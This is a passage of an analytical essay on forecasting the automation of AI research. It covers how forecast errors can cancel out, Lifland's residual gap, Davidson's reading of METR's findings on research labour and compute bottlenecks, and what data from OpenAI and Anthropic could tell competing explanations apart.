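Suppose two forecasters both correctly predict that an automated coder will arrive in 20 months. One expected 40 months of work at twice the normal speed, and the other expected 20 months of work with no help from AI. At least one was wrong about both the amount of work and the speed-up, but the errors cancelled out. If the next milestone needs another 24 months of work at normal speed, the first forecaster will expect it within 12 months and the second in 24.

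A single arrival date is an even weaker test of a small allowance. Lifland's residual gap delayed the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by about three and a half months, but the forecast's 80% interval ran from 2025 to beyond 2050, so almost any arrival date is about as likely with the gap as without it.

To test one part of a model, forecasters need a measurement that depends mainly on that part. Davidson tried to do this with METR's findings by examining each link in the feedback loop separately. He concluded that better AI was producing much more research labour than he had thought. He changed his view of compute bottlenecks only slightly, partly because some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs. He also thought that a given amount of research now produced somewhat more progress, thanks to methods such as reinforcement learning.

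If AI didn't cause the acceleration and research labour grew less than Davidson thinks, each unit of research must have produced more progress than expected. Both this explanation and Davidson's fit the doubled pace at Anthropic, but they imply different delays. Progress that comes from abundant AI labour could slow when a company runs short of chips for experiments, while progress that comes from an unusually productive method could slow when the company has used up the method's easy gains.

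More detailed data could separate the two. If AI labour is responsible, research areas where agents succeed more often should have sped up more than others. OpenAI has begun to publish success rates for different kinds of work, but not how much faster each kind is progressing. Anthropic gave METR data on its algorithms, computing power and individual researchers' contributions, then withheld most of the details from the public report.
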